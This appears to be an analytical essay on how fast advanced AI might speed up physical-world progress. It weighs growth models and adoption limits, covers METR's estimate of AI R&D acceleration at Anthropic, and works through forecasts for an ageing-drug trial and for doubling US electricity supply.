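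Fixed waits are one kind of input shortage. After the invention of farming, economic growth became roughly 30 times faster before population growth began to hold it back. From this single case, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a 40% chance that some new limit appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. They lower that figure because the known inputs look ample. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. With no gain in efficiency, growth of 30% a year could continue for 16 years before buildings covered the rest, much of which is farmland and forest.

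They also point to China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so explosive growth would need only twice China's peak rate. China is an imperfect guide, because it was mostly installing technology that other countries had already developed. But it grew that fast without AI or cheap robots.

### Growth tied to computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more moderate result, although he too assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for output to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Growing food, producing energy and doing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality and literature may be supplementary.

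As computing power grows, AI takes over all the bottleneck work. In the simplest version of the model, output then becomes

Y = A·(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, H is human work, measured by the computing needed to replace it, and A is a constant. Since Q keeps growing and H does not, H becomes negligible and output grows at the same rate as computing. Using AI for science raises growth further but does not make it infinite.

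This limit on growth need not be low. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29% a year, which is almost explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. The model takes the growth of computing as given and, for physical work, treats energy and computing as one combined resource, so it cannot show how long people would wait for a chip factory or a power line.

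*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) treats physical work separately. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that machines struggle with tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup, and do well at tasks people find hard, such as algebra. If people must keep doing an essential half of production with no gain in productivity, output grows half as fast as computing.

In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of thinking. With computing growing by 22% a year, AI takes over the thinking after about 12 years and the physical work after 92. These dates are unreliable because the example sets the world's AI computing at 10²² operations a year, while Bara's introduction gives that figure per second. With the units corrected, AI could take over the physical work after about six years.

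The example also has only 500,000 workers. For the 160 million in the United States, the corrected wait is about 35 years. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, the wait is again about six years. None of these figures includes the time to build the robots.

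### Speed limits on adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. In their account, a technology passes through three stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into useful products, and finally people and organisations adopt them.

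In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Companies therefore need people to use a product before they can make it much better, so slow adoption also slows innovation. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. By his figures, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. The figures come from a 2024 survey, so current use is higher.

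Narayanan also gives the example of electric power in factories. Owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came around the 1920s, roughly 40 years after the first power stations, after owners had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged their buildings around the flow of work.

Few of these limits are physical. Someone who had understood the better layout in 1890 could have built a factory that way in a year or two. A company can also put more self-driving cars on the road at once, or simulate rare events. The argument is strongest where many people have to change their habits, contracts or laws, because faster thinking does little to make them agree sooner.

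### What fits into two years?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expects radical new technologies within a year or two of superhuman AI. She also thinks such AI could come soon. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that extending the recent trend in AI research would bring superintelligence within a year.

Two years is enough time for two consecutive year-long rounds, about 100 week-long rounds, or about 700 day-long rounds. Cotra's expectation is therefore much more plausible for software, new materials or small devices than for a drug that patients have to take for a year.

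Ramez Naam, a technologist and clean-energy investor, and Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI, are more sceptical and point to experiments and hardware. In a 2014 essay, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, Naam argued that companies such as Intel already resemble a superhuman intelligence. They combine thousands of engineers with large computers and use the resulting chips to design better ones, yet this has not led to runaway progress. This is good evidence that self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because better chips never made Intel's engineers more numerous or more intelligent.

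### The quantities in dispute

Most of the disagreement comes down to five quantities.

| Quantity | Value that favours a fast forecast | Value that favours a slow forecast | Main kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that must wait | Small | Large | Physics and institutions |
| Number of serial rounds | Few, because AI designs each test well | Many, because each result brings surprises | AI capability |
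| Chance of a workaround | High | Low | AI capability and physics |
| How easily other inputs replace a scarce one | Easily | Hardly at all | Technology |
| Whether AI does all human work | Yes, including physical work | No, some essential tasks stay with people | AI capability and institutions |

Forecasters usually agree about the physics, such as how long an elephant is pregnant or how much energy it takes to turn ore into iron, but disagree about whether a goal requires those steps. For example, Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year if robots can do every job and permits take no time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades because they assume that today's firms and laws will change at their usual pace. A person could accept both estimates and still not know which conditions will hold.

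Disputes about AI capability will become easier to settle as new systems appear, since anyone can watch whether a robot can repair a chip-making machine. Disputes about institutions are harder to settle because they concern what people will choose. Erdil and Besiroglu expect governments to control AI about as well as they have controlled nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties, and less tightly than they regulate nuclear power. They also cite England's attempt to keep its industrial machinery to itself by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and merchants to export machines. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s onwards, and the government had given up the bans by the 1840s. This suggests that one country cannot hold back a valuable technology worldwide. It is weaker evidence about domestic permits, which delayed the SunZia power line for years, because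 that line could not be built elsewhere.

### From twofold to a hundredfold

A formula from Erdil and Besiroglu shows how much one of these quantities matters. Suppose AI provides unlimited work on most tasks but cannot do a share f of them, and that people and machines move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task replaces another. With σ = ½ the factor is simply 1/f². If AI cannot do 70% of tasks, output doubles. If it cannot do 10%, output rises a hundredfold.

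Reassigning people to a fixed wait does not shorten it. If extra resources cannot speed up the tasks that AI leaves unchanged, the overall speedup is at most 1/f, where f is the fraction of the original time those tasks took, as in Amdahl's law.

| Share of tasks AI cannot do | Output if people and machines move to those tasks | Output if nothing extra helps with them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
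| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 16 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 400 times | 20 times |

The result is just as sensitive to σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87, based on how easily machines have replaced workers in the United States. With f at 10%, output rises 66-fold at the low end and almost 50-million-fold at the high end. The second figure is unrealistic because no real economy has unlimited AI work. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

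A forecast also depends on how long the change takes. A hundredfold rise means growth of 58% a year over ten years, or 12% a year over forty.

Slow growth at the start doesn't rule out fast growth later, because automating the last tasks raises output the most. Suppose σ is ½, AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year, and people move to the remaining tasks. When people still do 90% of tasks, output grows by 2.3% a year. When they do 10%, it grows by 23%, and when they do 5%, by 56%. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI won't necessarily keep behaving like earlier technologies. But if the last 5% of tasks are fixed waits, growth stops at the point where the formula gives the fastest growth.

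### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

A speed-up should appear first in AI research, because AI systems are good at writing software and computers can run many experiments at once. The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

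The main figure was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's explanations for the drop to 1.4 were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

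METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, outsiders cannot check its reasons, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

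A twofold speed-up in progress requires a much larger speed-up in the researchers' work. Cotra reasons that AI models improve because companies use more computing to train them and researchers find better algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and training compute kept growing at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. She allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing stays the same, the work has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

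Earlier measurements were harder to interpret. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as a few years before, though the company thinks this overstates the true gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. METR (2026) pointed out in a July note that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If coding was half the job and the quality of code stayed the same, a common formula gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8.

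Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the fourfold gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a 40-fold gain would much more than double the pace. If Cotra's estimate is right, Redwood was closer. Even Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, according to Mowshowitz, had expected progress this year to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast.

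More computing may also explain part of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Ten times as much labour with the same computers gives 3.5 times as much progress, while ten times as much of both gives ten times as much. A company whose researchers speed up therefore has a strong reason to buy them more computers. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

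Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or computers only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. In September, they estimated from engineers' reports that the gain per point had been about 9% since coding agents appeared, but was rising. They describe the calculation as rough, and they made it before METR published its assessment.

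### Why speed in software tells little about speed in matter

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a computer can usually tell whether an answer is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI progress has sped up on three of four measures, mainly because of models that reason step by step, but that the speedup may not extend to areas where answers are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, which speeds up AI research, without becoming equally good at the work that makes up most of the economy.

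They also show how progress can stall within software. If training a model involves two processes that each take half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the gain to twofold. Further progress then has to come from the process that is harder to improve.

Software researchers can relieve a shortage of experiments in ways that other researchers often cannot. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster coding only shifts the bottleneck to computers, power and data. But Anthropic can buy more computers and run more experiments, whereas a drug company cannot pay to make a patient's third year of treatment come sooner. Ten rounds that must run one after another take ten days if each is a one-day AI experiment, but ten years if each is a one-year trial.

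Fast progress in software matters to the disputes about capability because it raises the chance that AI will soon control robots well, design better drugs or find workarounds, which could shorten many physical projects. It is not evidence about how long concrete takes to harden, how soon a disease appears or how fast the deep ocean warms.

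## How should a forecast allow for steps that cannot be hurried?

People who expect AI to transform the physical world often forecast economic growth, but a growth rate is little help in predicting when any particular thing will exist. In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed forecasting individual technologies instead. Epoch argues that even if AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, we could not tell from that figure whether people had settled other stars or learned to copy a brain into a computer.

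Under the proposal, a forecaster first picks a technology and defines it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light. The forecaster next makes assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers exist, how fast they think and which machines they control, and then estimates how long those workers would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use.

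### Is such forecasting possible?

Engineers have long used physics to work out whether a future technology could exist, a practice called exploratory engineering. Armstrong and Sandberg, for example, combined a 1980s design for a self-copying probe with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades people could launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Such work rarely includes assumptions about AI, and Epoch knows of only one public analysis that does, Binder's estimate of how fast a solar power system built by robots could double.

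Another objection is that the future is too uncertain. Epoch replies that some engineers have seen far ahead. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first went to space. His equation gives the speed v that a rocket gains:

v = u·ln(m_0/m_1)

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, and m_0 and m_1 are the rocket's mass before and after it burns its fuel. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start about 12 times as heavy as it ends, ignoring losses on the way up. With gunpowder, at about 1 kilometre per second, it would need to start about 73,000 times as heavy.

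The writer Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early in proposing that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay telephone, radio and television signals almost worldwide. He got the orbit right but imagined crewed space stations.

Epoch admits that it picked successes and that including failures might make the record look much worse. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke also showed only that something was possible. Forecasting a date is harder because the date depends on how long each step takes and when someone decides to pay for it.

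Critics also doubt that anyone can model a mind far more capable than their own. Epoch suggests modelling AIs that only match the best human experts. If a billion of them could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. If they could not, the forecaster would at least learn what the obstacle is. Where the obstacle is a fixed wait, extra intelligence helps only by finding a workaround, so the forecaster has to estimate how likely a workaround is.

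### A method in six steps

Epoch leaves open how to estimate the time. One way is to work through the project in this order:

1. Define the outcome so that anyone could check later whether it has happened. "A cure for ageing" is too vague, but "a regulator approves a drug because it delays several diseases of old age" is clear enough.
2. Draw the chain of steps, showing which depend on others and which can overlap. The critical path sets the earliest date.
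3. Mark each step as thought, labour, permission or a fixed wait, and split any step that mixes them.
4. Count the serial rounds, including those that follow a failure.
5. For each fixed wait, look for a workaround, and estimate its chance of success and the time needed to develop it.
6. Add up the shortest time, then the longer cases, and give each a probability.

Identifying the steps that cannot be hurried is the hardest part, because people tend to mistake a step's usual duration for its physical minimum. Old records help, since the fixed part of a step can't last longer than the quickest comparable case. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) reports that the typical American power project completed in 2024 took 55 months from its request for a grid connection to commercial operation, up from 22 months in 2008. Projects have changed since then, but physical limits probably don't explain most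 of the extra 33 months.

Comparing places also helps. According to a Senate Energy Committee document, Texas adopted a more basic form of grid access in 2012, and its projects wait about two years less for a connection than those in other states. A forecaster should count those two years as time spent getting permission. AI could draft the applications in minutes, but officials and neighbours would still have to agree.

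### Why one percentage discount misleads

Suppose a trial needs ten years of follow-up, and there is a 30% chance that researchers can replace it with a two-year test. The average is

0.3·2 + 0.7·10 = 7.6 years

The follow-up will last either two years or the usual ten, so the forecast should show both cases with their probabilities, 30% and 70%. The average is 7.6 years, 24% less than usual, but a company that raised only enough money for 7.6 years would have a 70% chance of running out before the results arrived.

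The discount causes a bigger error when several steps overlap. Suppose a treatment needs three such ten-year studies, run side by side, and each has a separate 30% chance of a shortcut that cuts it to two years. All three are shortened only 2.7% of the time, and otherwise the treatment waits ten years for the slowest, so the average wait is 9.8 years. If a single discovery would shorten all three, the average falls back to 7.6 years. The forecaster therefore needs to know whether the shortcuts depend on the same discovery.

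When the three studies have to run one after another, they take 22.8 years on average, whether they have separate shortcuts or a shared one. But the chance of finishing in six years is 2.7% with separate shortcuts and 30% with a shared one.

Developing a workaround also takes time. Suppose researchers need three years to find out whether the two-year test is reliable. A team that waits for the answer before starting the test or the ten-year study finishes after 5 years if the test works and after 13 if it doesn't. Starting the ten-year study immediately costs more money, but the team then finishes after 10 years instead of 13 if the test doesn't work, which is the likelier case.

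### Worked example: a treatment that slows ageing

The outcome to forecast is the FDA approving a drug because it delays several diseases of old age. The closest existing plan is a trial of metformin, an old, cheap diabetes drug. *The TAME Trial*, from the American Federation for Aging Research, describes a six-year study of 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 sites.

The TAME trial would measure the time until a participant dies or develops heart failure, cancer or serious mental decline, or has a heart attack or stroke (Rolland, Sierra and colleagues, 2023, *Challenges in developing Geroscience trials*). Counting deaths alone would take too long in people who start out fairly healthy, according to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*. Rolland and colleagues think regulators are unlikely to recognise ageing itself as something to treat, although the FDA has accepted the trial's design.

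ARPA-H, an American government agency that funds health research, is investing up to $144 million over five years in PROSPR, a programme whose teams want to measure the effects of drugs for ageing within one to three years instead of decades. One team, led by UT San Antonio, will give 726 people in their 60s one of three existing drugs or a placebo. It hopes the FDA will accept "intrinsic capacity", a combined score of physical and mental abilities, as an endpoint.

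Ageing clocks are less ready for this role. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 clocks across 51 studies of drugs, diets and other treatments. Many clocks responded, but it is still unclear whether a short-term change means better health later. *Do we actually need aging clocks?* notes that the clocks lack the validation that established surrogate endpoints have.

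All the times in the table are assumptions. They apply from the day AI can do the thinking as well as the best experts.

| Step | Kind | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose existing drugs and design the trial | Thought | 1 month |
| Get approval to start | Permission | 2 months |
| Recruit 3,000 people | Labour | 6 months |
| Follow the participants | Fixed wait | 6 years, or 2 if regulators accept an early measure |
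| Analyse the results and review them | Mostly permission | 3 months |

One round therefore takes seven years, or three with an early measure. A newly designed drug would first need safety trials, which would add a year or more.

The forecast needs three more assumptions. The first is a 30% chance that regulators have accepted an early measure by the time the trial starts. The second is a separate 50% chance that the first round includes a drug that works. The third, which is optimistic, is that the second round includes one if the first doesn't.

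| Early measure accepted? | Rounds | Total time | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 3 years | 15% |
| Yes | 2 | 6 years | 15% |
| No | 1 | 7 years | 35% |
| No | 2 | 14 years | 35% |

In the 14-year case, instant design alone would save two months, while instant approval, recruitment, analysis and review would together save 22 months. Finding a good drug in the first round would save seven years, and an accepted early measure, which shortens follow-up, would save eight. The length of follow-up therefore matters most, and the number of rounds matters almost as much. If the chance of an accepted early measure rose from 30% to 60%, the chance of finishing within six years would rise by the same amount, from 30% to 60%.

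AI might predict better which drugs will work, and the trial can test several side by side, as the San Antonio team plans to do. A much more effective drug would also need less than six years of follow-up because, by the trial event formula, the trial would need fewer cases of disease.

### Worked example: doubling a country's electricity supply

The outcome in this case is a doubling of annual US electricity generation from its 2025 level. The United States generated 4,520 terawatt-hours (TWh) that year, only 19% more than in 2000, according to Pew Research Center's *Electricity generation has grown much more quickly in Asia than elsewhere*. Over the same period China went from 1,356 to 10,578 TWh, almost three doublings at about 8.4 years each. China's growth has slowed, however. Sixth Tone's *Inside China’s Historic Electricity Milestone and Clean Energy Revolution* (2026) reports that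 consumption grew 2.5 times in the past 15 years, which implies one doubling in about 11 years. A fast national doubling without advanced AI has therefore taken roughly 8 to 11 years.

American developers planned to add a record 86 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, according to the Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). About 43 gigawatts of this was solar, 12 wind, 6 gas and 24 batteries, which only store electricity. If solar plants produce 25% of their maximum output on average, wind farms 35% and gas plants 50%, the new plants would generate about 160 TWh a year. Doubling US generation at that pace would take 28 years. China's generation grew by almost 500 TWh in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *China added a Germany-sized electricity grid last year* (2026), and at that pace the United States would need nine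 years.

Advanced AI would presumably raise the pace, but not on its first day. Assume that additions stay at 160 TWh a year for a while, as permits and new factories catch up, and then double every D years. The total added in the t years after growth begins is

160·(D/ln 2)·(2^(t/D) − 1) TWh

The table gives the time to double supply, assuming that power lines and storage keep up and that owners replace any old plants they close.

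| Additions double every | No delay before growth | 2-year delay | 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 10 years | 12 years | 14 years |
| 2 years | 7 years | 9 years | 11 years |
| 1 year | 4 years | 6 years | 9 years |

Fixed waits hardly matter here, because they overlap across thousands of sites and add a few months at most. The speed at which factories and crews multiply matters most. With a two-year delay, shortening their doubling time from four years to one cuts the total from 12 years to 6. Shortening the delay from five years to two saves two or three years.

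The result then depends largely on whether robots can do the work, and the 30% chance used here is also a guess. If they can, additions double every year instead of every four. With a two-year delay, the forecast is then a 30% chance of six years and a 70% chance of twelve.

The most radical workaround is Binder's thin plastic solar film. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* calculates that with abundant robot labour such a system could double every ten days to a month, even if materials spent twelve days in transit between one step and the next. Once enough factories existed, a country could double its supply in well under a year. But the design is unproven, so it belongs in the forecast as a separate, low-probability case.

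Planned projects are a poor guide to future supply. The American Public Power Association reports that of the capacity for which American developers requested a grid connection between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. Someone who had counted on every request being built would have overestimated the supply from these projects almost eightfold.

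### Which steps to start now

If AI will soon do a thinking step in an hour, postponing that step until then delays the result by almost nothing, but each day's delay in starting a fixed wait makes it end a day later. If advanced AI arrives in four years, a seven-year study that starts now will have three years left to run, while one that starts when AI arrives will have seven.

The metformin trial shows how a late start delays a result. Its planners proposed the six-year trial about ten years ago, but it never started for lack of money, as Leslie (2026) reports in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging*. If it had begun in 2016, it would have ended around 2022. According to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*, the trial would cost $50 million to $75 million, and the longer it is delayed, the more likely it becomes that new FDA officials will go back on the agreement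 about its design.

Baseline measurements are a cheap way to start early. A blood sample taken in 2036 cannot show the state of someone's blood in 2026. PROSPR is possible partly because researchers have already followed large groups of people for years. One of its projects will search data and stored samples from finished trials for early signs that a treatment works (AFAR, 2026). Records of forests, reefs and ice sheets are useful in the same way.

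Starting construction early lets growth begin from a faster pace. Suppose the United States were already adding 500 TWh of electricity a year, as China does, when advanced AI arrived. With a two-year delay and additions doubling every four years, it would double its supply in under seven years instead of twelve. That gain is nearly as large as the one robots would bring. Long power lines are also good candidates for an early start, since the permits alone can take a decade.

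Stopping irreversible losses, such as extinctions, comes first, because no later effort can make up for them.

### When early work goes to waste

Better methods may make early work obsolete. When researchers designed the metformin trial, only the first generation of ageing clocks existed. Sehgal and colleagues found that these clocks responded to treatments in no clear pattern, while later clocks gave more consistent results. A trial that relied on an early clock might have produced a result that nobody trusted. Metformin could also be the wrong drug to test. *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* supports the trial for the regulatory precedent it would set, but predicts that metformin will do little for ageing.

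A seven-year study that starts now will finish before a faster method that takes three years only if that method is more than four years away. Forecasters rarely know when a new method will arrive, but starting the study doesn't rule out switching. If the faster method appears in year two, the researchers can abandon the old study and lose only the money and effort they have spent.

The objection is stronger when an early start uses up something scarce or is hard to reverse. A small research field may be able to afford only one large trial. A gas plant that opens just before solar power becomes far cheaper may run for 40 years anyway. The safest things to start early are those that many later methods would need, such as stored samples, baseline records and power lines. Sehgal and colleagues could calculate new clocks for old studies because those studies had kept detailed DNA measurements,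 not just the results of the clocks then in use.

### Scoring the forecasts

One way to score a dated forecast is to compare the actual pace of events with the predicted pace, but a single early reading can mislead. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, included predictions about AI companies' revenue and market value. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a member of the team that graded the scenario said that market value had been moving at 44% of the predicted speed but was about on trend a few months later.

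Probabilities need a different score, the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. The ageing example implies a 15% chance of approval within three years, 30% within six and 65% within seven. If the FDA has approved a drug by year seven, the seven-year forecast scores (1 − 0.65)², or 0.12. If it hasn't, the forecast scores 0.65², or 0.42. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

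One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and it can take seven years to arrive. It is better to score the steps as well, such as whether recruitment took six months and whether regulators accepted an early measure. A claimed minimum time is the easiest to test, because a single faster project refutes it.

### Minimum times that proved wrong

Vaccines give the clearest examples. In 2020, Barney Graham of the American government's Vaccine Research Center said he had never seen a vaccine take less than about 20 years, according to Discover's *The time of trials*. That April, Thompson (2020) wrote in the New York Times article *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?* that the record for a new vaccine was at least four years. He wrote that vaccine factories usually took around five years to build, and that approvals typically took a full year and could not be skipped or rushed the way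 other steps could. The FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine that December. Thompson was still partly right, because he had mentioned that emergency use might come sooner, and full approval did not follow until August 2021.

Science News' *How COVID-19 vaccines were made so quickly without cutting corners* compared the development of the Pfizer vaccine with earlier projects to see how long the different steps took.

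| Step | Earlier project | Pfizer vaccine | Days saved, as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting volunteers | 813 days for 101 people (rabies vaccine) | Under 16 weeks for more than 43,000 | About 730 |
| Waiting for enough infections | 529 days (HPV vaccine) | 105 days | 424 |
| Regulator's review | About 10 months | 21 days | About 283 |

The savings add up to 1,437 days, or almost four years. The rabies trial may have been unusually slow to recruit, so the first saving is probably too large. Still, about 70% of the total came from recruitment and review, which depend on labour and permission. The other 424 days were cut from a fixed wait, which was possible because the virus was spreading fast.

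Forecasts can also be too optimistic. In 1984, Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Thompson wrote in 2020 that researchers did not expect a successful vaccine until 2030 or later. The main error was that nobody knew how many rounds it would take to find a vaccine that worked, rather than a misjudgment of how long any one step would take.
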